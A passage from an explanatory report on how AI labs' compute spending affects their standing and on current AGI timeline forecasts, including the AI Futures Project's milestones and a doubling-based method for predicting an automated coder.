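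Meta already had large data centers and an established research group. Its Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-4. In April 2025 Meta previewed a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it was training on 32,000 chips. In June Meta paid about $14 billion for almost half of the data company Scale AI, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. The first model under Wang, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about ten months later.

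Spending has not put Meta or xAI in the lead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used ranking in late 2026. Meta's release that week was a cheap model for repetitive tasks. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had the AI data center with the most computing capacity in the world in early November, according to Epoch AI, although SpaceX doesn't have to use all of it for its own models.

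Catching up is much easier than advancing, partly because it gets cheaper every year. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.7 times as much computing, a company that waits two years can match an older model for about 4 percent of the original cost. It also knows that the goal is achievable, as Britain did when it started work on its atomic bomb, and it can hire people who have already done the work. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a level GPT-4 was the first to reach.

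A leading company has none of these advantages, so a government can't use the roughly two years xAI needed to join the leaders to estimate how quickly the same money would take the leaders to AGI. Anthropic's record is somewhat more relevant. Its annual rate of spending on compute has risen about 90-fold since 2023, close to the factor Jones had in mind, and over those years it moved to the top of the rankings. But its competitors also spent more, and some of its founders had helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI, so its rise doesn't show what the money achieved by itself.

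### Current forecasts

The best-known forecasts that AGI will arrive soon come from the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters define three milestones on the way to AGI. One is an automated coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The other two are a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that could automate all white-collar work. The last would satisfy many definitions of AGI. The November forecasts come from Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

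| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| Lifland, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (previously about 2030) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Automation of all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% chance in 2027 |

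The AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman researcher assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In August the team wrote that its forecasts had hardly changed, but three months later Lifland moved his by about three years, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. The forecasts could move back because the report's evidence is uncertain.

The forecasts change so much partly because they extend exponential trends. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speedup, estimate how often the result doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder. For example, if AI now makes programmers three times as fast and the required level is 33 times, the result has to grow from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings. The milestone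 is then 16 months away if the result doubles every four months, or 32 months away if it doubles every eight.

They adopted this method because time horizons have serious weaknesses for forecasting. Nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would, so changes to estimates depend on judgment as much as on measurement. In April, for example, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon (at an 80 percent success rate) from three years to one year because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

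Recent experience supports people who expect fast progress. Todd compared forecasts with the following 18 months and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but if they said something would happen in six months, it usually happened within 18.

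Jones expected companies to pay for larger models sooner than they did, whereas Todd's forecasters underestimated what the models would be able to do. Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, and many of its results come from the kind of test that Naam thinks is misleading. Even someone who predicted every test score correctly could misjudge when AI will be able to do most jobs.

Forecasters disagree mainly about how much of AI research AI can take over. According to Zvi, many people now think AI mainly lacks research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. If models acquire it as they improve, they could do every part of the research. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic withheld the details of that analysis. Naam expects much slower progress because real work inside AI companies is messier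 than the tests.

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the shortest forecasts predict, a data center ordered now would open too late to make much difference, since it takes one to two years to build, and a new chip plant would open several years too late. A company could still speed up its research by moving chips away from serving customers or by buying capacity that others had already built. If Naam is right, there is time to build much more, but companies may then be waiting for models to learn from real work, which could take a long time even with plenty of chips.
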